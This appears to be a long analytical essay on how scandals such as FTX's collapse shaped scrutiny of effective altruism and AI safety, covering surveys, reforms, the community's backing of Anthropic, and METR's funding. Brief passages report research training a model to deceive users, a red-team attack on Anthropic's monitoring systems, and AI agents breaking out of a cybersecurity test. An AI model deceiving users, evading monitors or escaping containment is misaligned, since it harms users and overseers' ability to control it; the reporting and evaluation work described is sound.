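Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people surveyed in December 2022. The Centre helped run the survey, and some of the questions were about the Centre itself. Respondents recalled being more satisfied with the community before the crisis, by about half a point on a ten-point scale. About 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about organisations such as the Centre and Open Philanthropy, and 48% had concerns about those organisations' leaders. Most still trusted the organisations, but 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

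People who gave higher priority to longtermist causes, including AI risk, were less worried on every question. This may help explain why AI safety researchers tended to treat FTX as effective altruism's failure rather than their own.

*Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) covers a survey run a year later, from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction among 398 respondents was 6.77, down from 6.99, and trust in the Centre and Open Philanthropy had also slipped.

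| Statement | Survey | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crisis gave me concerns about EA's principles | December 2022 | 25% | 66% |
| The community has responded well so far | December 2022 | 47% | 21% |
| It should spend significant time reflecting on the crisis, at the cost of other priorities | December 2022 | 47% | 37% |
| It should look very different as a result | December 2022 | 39% | 42% |
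| It should change more than it already has | December 2023 to January 2024 | 46% | 26% |
| It has a vacuum of leadership | December 2023 to January 2024 | 41% | 22% |

By the second survey, Mintz had finished its investigation and most of the reforms at Effective Ventures were under way, yet more respondents wanted further change than didn't. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show that demand for change had grown, and one of the researchers later thought the question about leadership was somewhat leading. Both surveys also missed members who had already left in disgust, so they probably understate the loss of trust.

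Of the 304 people who gave reasons for their dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, and 4% named OpenAI's board crisis. Broader objections to the movement's priorities and leadership were more common.

The public barely noticed that effective altruism was involved. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* (2022) gave Rethink Priorities a baseline from before the collapse, using a survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023) found no dramatic rise in awareness by October 2023. After checks on whether people really knew the term, about 3% of Americans had heard of effective altruism, or 1% on a stricter test.

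Elsey and Moss (2025) surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 for *Wave 2 of Pulse*. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. They estimated that 1% to 2% had really heard of effective altruism. Far more people had heard of Bankman-Fried (20%) or FTX (16%), and both figures had fallen since the previous summer.

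Between 65% and 70% of those who knew of effective altruism viewed it positively. Those who had also heard of FTX rated it lower than those who had not (4.4 against 5.6, using the stricter measure of awareness). If only 1% to 2% of 5,600 people knew of the movement, these results rest on roughly 56 to 112 people. The survey predates the White House's attacks on effective altruism, which may have made the movement better known and less liked.

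The Centre's leaders found such results reassuring. West (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, concluded that the crash had not changed overall sentiment towards the movement very much. That was a fair reading of the averages, but they are a poor guide to whether an institution needs investigating. An organisation has a problem if nearly a third of its members have lost trust in their leaders, even if the public has never heard of it.

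### Criticism that nobody forced

In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for criticism of its own movement and for "red teaming", which means searching a plan for flaws on behalf of the people who made it. On 1 October, weeks before FTX failed, the organisers announced that they had received 341 entries and would give $120,000 to 31 of them.

The top prizes went to technical work. Alex Bates criticised the model that GiveWell uses to compare charities, and Jennifer Lin reviewed "biological anchors", a method of forecasting advanced AI by comparing computers with the human brain. Other prizewinners examined institutions. Nuño Sempere questioned Open Philanthropy's spending on criminal justice reform, and a pseudonymous author criticised the Centre's record in building the community, including its habit of running more projects than it could staff. So members could examine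 a funder's choices without a scandal, at least when enough of the results were public for an outsider to assess them.

One entry did warn about FTX. In *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, someone calling himself Sven Rone argued that relying on very rich donors, particularly Bankman-Fried, gave the movement a reason to adopt opinions that suited those donors. He thought organisations such as 80,000 Hours were too admiring of Bankman-Fried and too uncritical of the cryptocurrency business.

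The essay won none of the main prizes and doesn't seem to have changed anyone's dealings with FTX in the two months before the bankruptcy. Rone was worried about the donor's influence on people's judgment, so it would be unfair to call the essay a missed warning of fraud. But he did identify the dependence on the donor, and his argument would have been just as good if FTX had been honest.

Unsurprisingly, the judges preferred the work on GiveWell. A judge can check a flaw in a spreadsheet, and GiveWell can correct it. An essay about conflicts of interest can't be checked in the same way, and the people best placed to act on it were often receiving the donor's money.

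Several organisations also keep a public page of their mistakes. GiveWell's includes a 2007 episode in which Holden Karnofsky promoted the organisation online under false names. Such a page can record errors that no reporter would care about, but the organisation decides what counts as a mistake. In July 2024, critics complained that the Centre discussed FTX on its page without admitting to any mistake by its own staff, and that 80,000 Hours did not mention the 2018 warnings on its page.

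### What outside pressure changed

The reforms at Effective Ventures mostly dealt with problems people there already knew about. Robinson writes that the boards had begun to discuss reforms before the collapse but had taken few significant steps. The rule requiring new trustees to disclose conflicts dates from October 2022, a month before FTX's bankruptcy. After the bankruptcy, the charities appointed chief executives, hired more lawyers and finance staff, and rewrote their policies within about a year. Robinson says the charities did none of this on the Charity Commission's recommendation. But the investigations and the prospect of paying FTX's creditors surely made it more urgent.

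Donor checks are a less encouraging example. After the BitMEX case, the Centre was supposed to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. The new policy requires checks only on people who give more than $50,000. If the old checks failed, the threshold was not the reason, and Robinson could not tell how much work staff had put into them. He doubts that even the new process would have caught FTX, because the main database used for the checks relies on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct.

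Effective Ventures has changed how it judges donors. Its staff now give more weight to a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, and keep a list of people whose money they will refuse. In at least one case, a project decided not to approach someone because of the new process. The process might have made a difference with Bankman-Fried, whose honesty some people in the community already doubted.

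The most useful new lesson may have come from projects spending FTX money before they had received it. The charities introduced budget controls and required projects to keep enough in reserve to survive a crisis. They also decided to close the whole structure and turn the projects into independent organisations, partly so that one project's donor could no longer create legal problems for the others. No prizewinning contest entry appears to have proposed this, and the extent of the risk the projects shared became clear only under the threat of a lawsuit.

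The pressure also made people more guarded, and not only while the lawyers were in charge. In the December 2023 survey, 31% of respondents said they had stopped using the name "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects. Many leaders told Robinson that the forum's culture of criticism made them reluctant to write there. He worries that publicising every error of judgment would make people too cautious, and he would reserve public condemnation for clear bad intent. An organisation that follows this advice will be a kinder place to work, but outsiders will hear less about the ordinary misjudgments that are easiest to learn from.

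Waiting for a crisis also made the reforms harder and more expensive. Lawyers charge more for urgent work, and Effective Ventures had to separate its British and American arms while a regulator was investigating one of them. Robinson recalls someone who was excited about a career writing the kind of policies the charity needed, but didn't want to write them under that much scrutiny.

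## Large decisions that had no scandal to expose them

Effective Ventures rewrote its rules under pressure from a bankruptcy, a regulator and its own lawyers. The AI safety community has made larger decisions without that pressure. The most important was to back Anthropic. Like the 2017 grant to OpenAI, that decision put money, staff and trust in a company building some of the most advanced AI.

### The bet on Anthropic

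Anthropic's founders raised much of their early money from people who worried about AI. Kando's *Corporate information*, an entry in a company database, lists Jaan Tallinn, the investor Jim McClave and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the early investors. Dustin Moskovitz also invested in 2021, and Caroline Ellison of Alameda and Nishad Singh of FTX invested a little later.

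FTX's own stake was much bigger. Clifton Bay Investments, a company in Bankman-Fried's group, put in $499,999,900, and Kando records a 7.84% stake for FTX. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares to institutional buyers in 2024 for $884 million, though that figure may not cover every sale. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion in June 2026, when the company was preparing to list its shares. At that valuation, 7.84% would be worth about $76 billion, although new share issues would have shrunk the percentage. The estate's lawyers watched the stake closely because it could repay creditors, but they had no reason to ask whether people who feared AI should have helped to start another AI company.

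Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, a profile from July 2023, describes why Anthropic's founders started the company. They wanted a company that put safety first, and they believed that leading on safety required building advanced models as well as writing papers. One of the company's researchers, Evan Hubinger, was trying to train a version of its model, Claude, to deceive users, to test whether standard training methods would remove the deception. That kind of experiment requires a capable model, and outside researchers rarely have full access to one.

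Critics inside the community thought that Anthropic would make the race faster and more respectable. In a debate with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but argued that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem, but he too would have preferred nobody to be moving towards superintelligence. Some people who joined the company have publicly discussed whether to refuse its shares. One employee replied that friends and colleagues probably distort a person's judgment more than shares do.

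The community argued about Anthropic, but no one person or organisation had made the decision to support it. Several investors bought shares, Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser joined the board, and many researchers took jobs, each for their own reasons. Open Philanthropy had published its reasons for the OpenAI grant and promised a review after three years, but nobody seems to have published a comparable account of what the community expected from Anthropic, or of what would count as failure.

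Outsiders paid some attention before 2026, mostly in single articles, but none of it amounted to an examination of Anthropic's original bet. Vox described the paradox of a safety company building the technology it feared, and Politico reported Moskovitz's investment and Muehlhauser's board seat in October 2023. Two weeks after OpenAI's board crisis, Kantrowitz (2023) asked in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* whether anyone could rely on the trust that would eventually choose most of Anthropic's directors. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of "regulatory capture", meaning that the company was spreading fear to get rules that suited it. Albergotti thought Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere.

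### METR and Moskovitz's shares

In mid-September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. He suggested METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and investigates incidents.

On 14 September Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack writer, posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and demanded a congressional investigation. He argued that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that Good Ventures pays for most of the organisations around Anthropic, including those that fund METR. He concluded that METR could not afford to let Anthropic fail, and wrote, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He added that the same money paid the Tarbell Center's reporters to spread alarm, which increased demand for evaluators.

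The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos described it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos did not check whether it was true. Some readers said it reminded them of Bankman-Fried. A day later, Barrabi's New York Post report *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (2026) traced METR's origins to effective altruism and mentioned Bankman-Fried's early investment in Anthropic. Sacks also criticised METR, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026).

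Moskovitz replied that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organisation. Neither reply addressed the foundation's own interest in Anthropic's success. Coefficient Giving also gets most of its money from Good Ventures, regardless of which of the two owns the shares.

| Bass's claim | Evidence |
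|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation holds Anthropic shares | Moskovitz confirmed it |
| They are worth more than $7.7 billion | Possible, but this is the top of the range: Forbes estimated the stake at up to 0.8% |
| They make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Unproven: its latest tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic |
| Good Ventures' money reaches METR | Unproven: neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among METR's named donors, but the list is incomplete |
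| Anthropic in effect pays METR | METR refuses money from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models |
| The same money supports Tarbell | Well documented: Coefficient Giving is by far its largest funder |

Bass's $7.7 billion equals 0.8% of Anthropic at a $965 billion valuation, so he seems to have treated Forbes's upper limit as the actual figure. If the foundation's $10.1 billion did not include the shares, they would make up about 43% of the combined total. That percentage would be higher if the filing had already counted some of their value. Either way, a large part of Good Ventures's assets depends on Anthropic's value. American foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. On $7.7 billion, that is roughly $385 million, more than eight times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023.

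The link to METR is the weakest part of the argument. METR names donors such as the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, and it can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had earlier written in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to such donations if they made up less than half its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

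Bass's post left out some ties that are easier to document. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backer, Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. METR's older page *Holden Karnofsky* lists him as an unpaid adviser and discloses his financial interest in Anthropic through his wife. According to METR's *Updates*, the organization announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its funding page names donors but not amounts.

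Publishing the amounts would settle much of the dispute. Epoch AI, a research group that also tests AI models, does this. Its *Support us* page lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Bass's argument would have applied much better to Epoch, but Amodei had not proposed to put Epoch's staff inside his company.

METR's need for access to companies' models may threaten its independence more than its donors do. A company can withdraw free use of its models or object to a report, while a foundation's wealth affects METR only through a long chain of other people's decisions. The terms Anthropic announced in October address part of the access problem. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, and that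 METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic can still decide whether to give those employees access again.

METR's published work gives the theory little support. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but questioned the company's methods. An evaluator might still publish modest criticism while avoiding the most damaging kind. METR has also tested OpenAI's monitoring, so someone could compare how severely it judged similar faults at the two companies.

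It was reasonable for people to start asking about METR's funding when they did, because its independence had mattered less earlier. In an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited any model or provided meaningful oversight. But the dispute was about who should check Anthropic, and people said little about whether the community had been right to help create the company.

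A leaked draft of an AI bill brought critics closer to that subject in October. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed choices that he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated purpose, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the end of its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei replied at length, citing decisions such as supporting SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who discusses the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these decisions had required substantial sacrifices from the company. The argument about Anthropic's conduct was serious, but neither Calvin nor Amodei was explaining the investors' choice in 2021.

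### Quiet advice before 2023

Until the pause letter, most of the community preferred to advise companies and officials privately. Its members worried that public alarm might make the technology more attractive to people who wanted power, or turn AI safety into a partisan cause, as happened to environmentalism in the United States. Few voters would have listened before ChatGPT anyway.

Criticism could also make the community more private. Journalists were free to report on effective altruism's main conference in 2015, and one wrote in Vox that the movement's preoccupation with AI might be a mistake. The organisers changed the rule for later conferences. The reporter has since decided he was wrong about AI, but the change would have made it harder for anyone else to report on the movement's plans.

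The main drawback of this approach was probably delay. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even the fairly light SB 53. Laws that demand more could take longer. In his account of SB 1047's defeat, Scott Alexander did not ask why the safety community was still new to politics, even though some of its members had been worried about AI for 20 years.

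No scandal exposed this choice to stay quiet. That would have required something like a fatal accident that researchers had predicted in private, followed by a leaked memo in which they agreed not to warn the public. The subject came up because the Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky spoke out, and people argued about whether they should have. A few of the field's experts have since called the neglect of public opinion a mistake, but nobody seems to have examined what the private advisers asked for before 2023 and how much of it they got. Many of those advisers still work in the field and could be asked.

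### Which research gets the money

Donors also decide which AI safety ideas researchers get to test. Open Philanthropy granted $28 million for technical AI safety research in 2024, and 68% of it went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do. That left about $9 million for all other approaches, including interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) and theoretical work on why a system might pursue the wrong goals. The figures come from a LessWrong analysis summarised in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*.

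That may have been a good choice. Governments and companies can't set sensible limits on AI without measuring it. Some of the field's experts also regret its reliance on abstract theory, and measurement is a remedy for that. One year's grants can also be misleading. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*.

The doubts are mostly about whether the research would have been funded without the donor's money. Members of the community argue on their forums about whether AI companies would have paid for interpretability research themselves, because customers want systems they can understand. The same question applies to benchmarks, since companies like to advertise good scores. If a company would have funded a project anyway, the donor's money made little difference, however good the research was.

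It is hard to imagine a scandal about how donors divide their grants. The clearest trigger would be a model that passed every safety evaluation and then caused a disaster, which might lead people to ask why donors had put so much money into evaluations. OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, but the public argument that followed was about containment, regulation and who should inspect AI companies. If a neglected line of research would have worked, there is no evidence to show it. The LessWrong analysis shows that an outsider can add up the grants without a scandal, because Open Philanthropy publishes them. But judging whether a different division of the money would have been better takes expertise, and most of the experts receive grants from the same few donors.

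### Were these decisions ignored for good reason?

These decisions may have escaped investigation because they were sound, but they involved too much money to be unimportant. Open Philanthropy's technical grants for 2024 alone came to almost as much as the estimated $32 million that the FTX Future Fund committed to AI safety, and reporters and bankruptcy lawyers pursued FTX's money for years. The sums at Anthropic are much larger. Its founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit* reports the company's estimate that about 20% of its shares will eventually serve the public good. At the June valuation, that would be about $193 billion, more than forty times what Coefficient Giving had reported giving to all causes by late 2025. Much of it may go to causes other than AI safety, and the total could shrink if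 the share price falls.

The second explanation is better. In the invented example of 100 decisions, 72 of the 86 that escaped attention were sound, so an unexamined decision is more likely to be good than bad. That is reassuring about a typical decision, but these three were large and disputed from the start. Informed people disagreed about them for reasons that nobody has resolved, so the lack of a scandal is weak evidence of who was right.

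Anthropic's success makes the error especially easy to make. If the company had run out of money in 2023, critics would probably have asked why safety donors had backed a second AI laboratory after OpenAI, but the reasons for backing it would have been just as good or bad as they are now. Its valuation shows that investors expect large profits, but they can set a share price without knowing whether the company has made AI safer. Its effect on safety depends on what its founders, staff and rivals would have done without it.

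## How scandals shape histories of the field

A historian of FTX can draw on a criminal trial, a bankruptcy, a regulator's inquiry and many private messages, and Musk's lawsuit produced a similar record of OpenAI's board crisis. Few documents explain the community's bet on Anthropic. Because historians need sources, decisions that nobody examined at the time are likely to be left out of histories too.

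Scandals also give writers convenient dates for dividing a movement's history into periods. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, described the publicity for William MacAskill's 2022 bestseller as longtermism's "coming out party", and wrote that the public mood changed that November, when FTX declared bankruptcy. AFP described a movement that grew steadily until 2022, suffered badly from FTX's collapse and was recovering by late 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism divides its own past similarly. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, and his chief of staff report in *Building sustainable momentum* that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025.

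These dates fit effective altruism much better than AI safety. The number of people working full time on AI safety more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, which doesn't look like a slump. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, and it probably changed the field far more. A writer who starts a new period with FTX can easily credit the scandal with changes that ChatGPT caused.

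A scandal can also make a minor event look important. In 2012 MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, and encouraged him to earn money and give it away, as MacAskill's movement advised many students to do. Émile Torres, Gebru's collaborator, argues in Truthdig's *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* that without this conversation Bankman-Fried probably wouldn't be in prison. That may be true, but histories mention the lunch only because of a later fraud that nobody there could have predicted.

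### What short histories include

Three accounts from 2026 show what writers keep when they have little space. The first is the AFP explainer in The Standard. The second is Dylan Gyauch-Lewis's October essay in The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine. Roughly the first 1,600 words of that essay cover the movement's rise and its philosophy. William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote the third for Compact in July.

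| | AFP explainer | The New Republic (first 1,600 words or so) | Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankman-Fried's downfall | Yes, without naming FTX | Yes | Yes, without naming FTX |
| Taking his money | No | Only as part of rich donors' patronage | No |
| Handling the 2018 warnings about him | No | No | No |
| Backing OpenAI | Only Musk's part in founding it | No | No |
| Backing Anthropic | Only Bankman-Fried's investment | No | Only its founders' pledges to donate |
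| Publishing the pause letter | No | No | No |
| Publishing Yudkowsky's Time essay | No | No | Yes |
| Dismissing Altman | No | No | No |
| Sponsoring SB 1047 | No | No | No |
| Main turning point | Coxon's resignation in September 2026 | FTX's collapse, then the Defense Department's attack on effective altruism | Peter Singer's 1972 essay |

All three writers include Bankman-Fried, but none mentions Altman's dismissal or SB 1047. A short history can leave out even a decision that received years of scrutiny. Bankman-Fried is easy to include because he is famous and a jury convicted him, whereas explaining why a nonprofit's directors could fire the head of such a valuable company would take several paragraphs.

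The three articles are about effective altruism in general, so leaving out a California bill is reasonable. Leaving out the movement's part in creating AI companies is harder to defend when the article is about the movement's influence on AI. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission, since ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), a similar explainer in a Paraguayan newspaper, reports in one sentence that the movement's donors financed Anthropic's founding and supported research at OpenAI.

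Gyauch-Lewis also takes much of the evidence about Bankman-Fried from the scandal itself. The essay cites the frank messages Bankman-Fried sent a journalist after FTX failed, and a plan to buy the island nation of Nauru as a refuge from disaster. The Nauru plan became public through a lawsuit by FTX's bankruptcy lawyers, who attributed it to a memo between Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe and an officer of FTX's foundation, but Gyauch-Lewis presents it as Bankman-Fried's own thinking.

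### Critics on the left

Critics had made most of their arguments before FTX failed. In Salon's *Selling "longtermism"* (2022), published that September, Torres attributed the philosophy's success to marketing and public relations. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) appeared on 17 October, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy, and reported complaints that the movement reflected white Western saviourism and preferred abstract maths to changing social structures. It cited the FTX Future Fund as an example of the money going to "theoretical menaces". After the bankruptcy, critics could also cite the fund as an example of the movement's poor judgment of people. The scandal gave them a larger audience and a better example, but their objections to the philosophy did not depend on it.

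The most ambitious critical history is Gebru and Torres's paper on "TESCREAL", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. The acronym covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements to transform humanity through technology or spread it through space. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises the thesis that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) comes from ideals rooted in Anglo-American eugenics.

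Gebru and Torres trace this ancestry mainly through published writings, overlapping membership and funding. This gives their history an advantage over one that starts with a scandal, because it would read much the same if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Crary's April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, similarly relies on texts by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others.

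The TESCREAL paper is much less useful for explaining particular decisions. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) lists Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen among the funders. Yet Andreessen's firm fought SB 1047, while Moskovitz's money had supported the group that helped to draft it. Gebru and Torres could answer that the two men want the same technological future and differ only about how to reach it safely, but a shared ideology still can't explain why they took opposite sides on the bill.

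Some of the people the paper describes don't recognise the group. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said he had never met a cosmist. Ozy Brennan argued in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, that Torres had taken philosophical thought experiments out of context and treated separate movements as one. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who is outside the movement, called the account highly polemical and thought it ignored much of AI's history.

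In *What is TESCREALism*, Morris uses the paper to help explain the fraud at FTX. The evidence does not justify this, because the Future Fund's staff held many of the same beliefs as Bankman-Fried, and investigators have found no sign that they knew he was stealing.

Torres's November 2023 Truthdig article collects about 18 months of controversies because Torres feared there had been so many that people would forget them. Torres also thought several would have received more attention if FTX had not overshadowed them, as Nyhan's research on crowded news would predict.

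One of these was Effective Ventures' purchase of Wytham Abbey, a 15th-century house near Oxford, to host events. Torres puts the price at $18.5 million, almost as much as the Future Fund had granted to AI projects by mid-2022. After Torres, a hostile critic, posted a picture of the house on Twitter, a member of the movement's forum who had not known about the purchase demanded an explanation. Torres's post led the community to discuss an expensive decision that involved no crime and no victims.

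But Torres did not check the catalogue carefully enough. It implies that Bankman-Fried was the source of $46 billion in committed funding, which is more than his fortune at its peak. The figure appears to be a 2021 estimate for all of effective altruism's donors. Torres also claims that the movement's leaders justified the abbey as a way to attract "the next Sam Bankman-Fried", but the quoted words came from a journalist at The New Yorker. A catalogue of scandals can preserve mistakes like these, and it omits decisions that went well.

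A new event can also lead writers to tell a different history of the field. Eight days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the software engineer Duncan (2026) published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long history of the rationalists. It starts with Yudkowsky and his Harry Potter fan fiction, then covers abusive experiments, race science, the movement's money and its route into government. Duncan argues that this history matters because the movement's former members now want the public to trust them on AI. That is a fair reason to look at their record, though Coxon's warning could be correct regardless of what happened in Berkeley group houses years earlier.

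### From Bankman-Fried to AI regulation

Conservative and accelerationist writers often use Bankman-Fried to introduce a story about regulation or Anthropic's money. *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers*, in Pirate Wires, says most people first heard of effective altruism when he fell. It then discusses the fortunes that AI company employees are about to give away, and predicts that Coefficient Giving and Longview will become very powerful very quickly. That prediction raises a good question about concentrated funding, which doesn't depend on Bankman-Fried.

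The connection is weaker in The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Page Hedley leads one of the two nonprofits that supported the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The Review notes that he was a director at Longview, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But Hedley held that job from 2024 to 2025, and the fund had closed in November 2022, so the grant doesn't explain why he wanted AI companies to slow down.

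Sometimes writers mention Bankman-Fried only to discredit someone else. In *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI*, Arvinte (2026) retold the New York Post's attack on METR for Romanian readers. Arvinte reminds them that Bankman-Fried shared METR's supposed ideology, but offers no evidence that he influenced METR's work.

Thibeau's history in Compact depends least on the scandal. He argues that television brought distant suffering into American homes, that the war made people distrust nation and religion, and that Singer then gave them a philosophy. He then turns to Anthropic's donations. He also quotes Yudkowsky on airstrikes and mentions the Zizians, a violent group that split from the rationalists. His main demand is that Congress make the networks that fund AI companies disclose their grants, but he does not discuss any grants himself. Coefficient Giving and the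 Survival and Flourishing Fund already publish many of theirs.

The hostile writers disagree about where the movement came from. Gebru and Torres trace it to eugenics, and Thibeau traces it to Victorian utilitarianism. Palantir's Shyam Sankar, quoted in ABC Color, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, saying both let an enlightened few restrict everyone else for their own good. Each has chosen an ancestor their own readers already dislike. Even a real resemblance between ideas can't show why a funder made a grant or why a director voted to fire Altman.

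### Being right about AI

People sympathetic to the movement increasingly say that events have proved it right. The journalist who criticised the movement's interest in AI in a 2015 Vox article now works for Coefficient Giving, and in 2026 he explained why he had changed his mind. He recalled meeting Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. He also cited two forecasters from the same circles who had predicted AI's progress in 2025 very accurately, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue.

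His evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that these people understood AI's importance before almost everyone else. Their successful careers are weaker evidence than the forecasts, because he picked people who had become important. A fair test would cover everyone at that 2015 conference who made confident predictions about AI, including those whose research led nowhere.

He also said that his own mistake had been dismissing the subject, and that the people he met disagreed about how dangerous AI was. One reader of his essay admitted badly underestimating AI but doubted that safety researchers had done much to reduce the danger. Another suggested that the researchers might have made things worse by helping the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI.

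The community's early warnings may have helped bring about what they predicted by persuading ambitious people that advanced AI was worth building. The Economist's editorial in the Hindustan Times praises effective altruists for predicting AI's rapid progress and notes that recent accidents resemble scenarios from their old blogs, but concludes that they probably sped the technology up by helping to create more AI companies. Accounts that cover only the successful predictions leave out this possible harm.

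### The 2026 publicity effort

The White House's attacks gave effective altruist organisations another reason to explain themselves. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP in November 2026 that having no leader was good for the movement, though it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Robinson described the movement as growing again and concerned with much more than AI. He said global health had for years received far more money than AI.

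He is right about the money, but grants are a poor measure of effective altruism's influence on AI, because effective altruists also started companies, advised legislators and sat on boards. A history that counted only donations would leave out most of what the movement's critics want explained.

People working on the movement's publicity have found criticism hard to answer. One of them wrote that on a bad day a single hostile thread could reach more people than everything favourable published that day. The same few criticisms came back with each news event, whatever its subject, so correcting factual errors rarely helped. This fits Vasterman's account of news waves. But the writer wants the movement to look better, and may be too quick to treat a recurring criticism as a habit of the press when critics might be repeating it because nobody has answered it.

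A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who left an affiliated fund in March 2026, argued that FTX damaged trust as well as the brand, so better communications can't repair the harm. They accused the Centre of building a positive account of the movement at the expense of an accurate one.

The Centre's leaders do sometimes admit mistakes. After the funding website Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, Robinson wrote that the community had once "extended trust too easily and too fast", apparently meaning the FTX years, and feared that Manifund was doing so again. Robinson was more candid than a publicity campaign requires, though a news event had again revived an old subject.

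### The books

Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* came out on 3 October 2023, the day Bankman-Fried's trial began. Lewis already had access to him before FTX collapsed, but the scandal turned scenes that might have explained a young billionaire's success into evidence about how a fraud could happen. Lewis also finished the book before Ellison and other former executives testified, so his intimate portrait of Bankman-Fried lacks some of the best evidence against him.

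Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, both published in May 2025, rely on the OpenAI board crisis. Both writers interviewed many people and reconstructed Altman's dismissal in detail. The dismissal had divided OpenAI's leaders, which probably made some of them more willing to talk and gave both books a natural climax. Hao relied on the crisis less, because she had reported on OpenAI years earlier and also investigated data workers in Kenya and datacentres in Chile.

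Readers can now check the books against depositions that became public in January 2026, which neither author could use. Hagey reported that Ilya Sutskever's case against Altman relied largely on screenshots from Mira Murati, months before Sutskever confirmed this under oath. Good reporters can evidently get important facts right without a subpoena, at least when a scandal has given their sources a reason to talk. But interviews can't replace every missing record, such as the review Open Philanthropy had planned of its OpenAI grant.

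### Should historians trust scandals more than insiders?

There is a good case for preferring a history built on scandals. Insiders choose which documents to release and which of their mistakes to discuss. They also want to protect their friends and keep their donors. A lawsuit such as Musk's can force people to hand over messages they would rather hide. Without FTX's collapse, the public would probably never have seen what Alameda's executives wrote about Bankman-Fried in 2018.

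Lawyers and reporters collect evidence about the dispute they are working on. A historian who used only their records would know what Murati texted Altman at 2:30 in the morning, but almost nothing about what Holden Karnofsky did in his years on OpenAI's board. The best source on why Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI is still the page it published at the time, which also disclosed the conflicts of interest.

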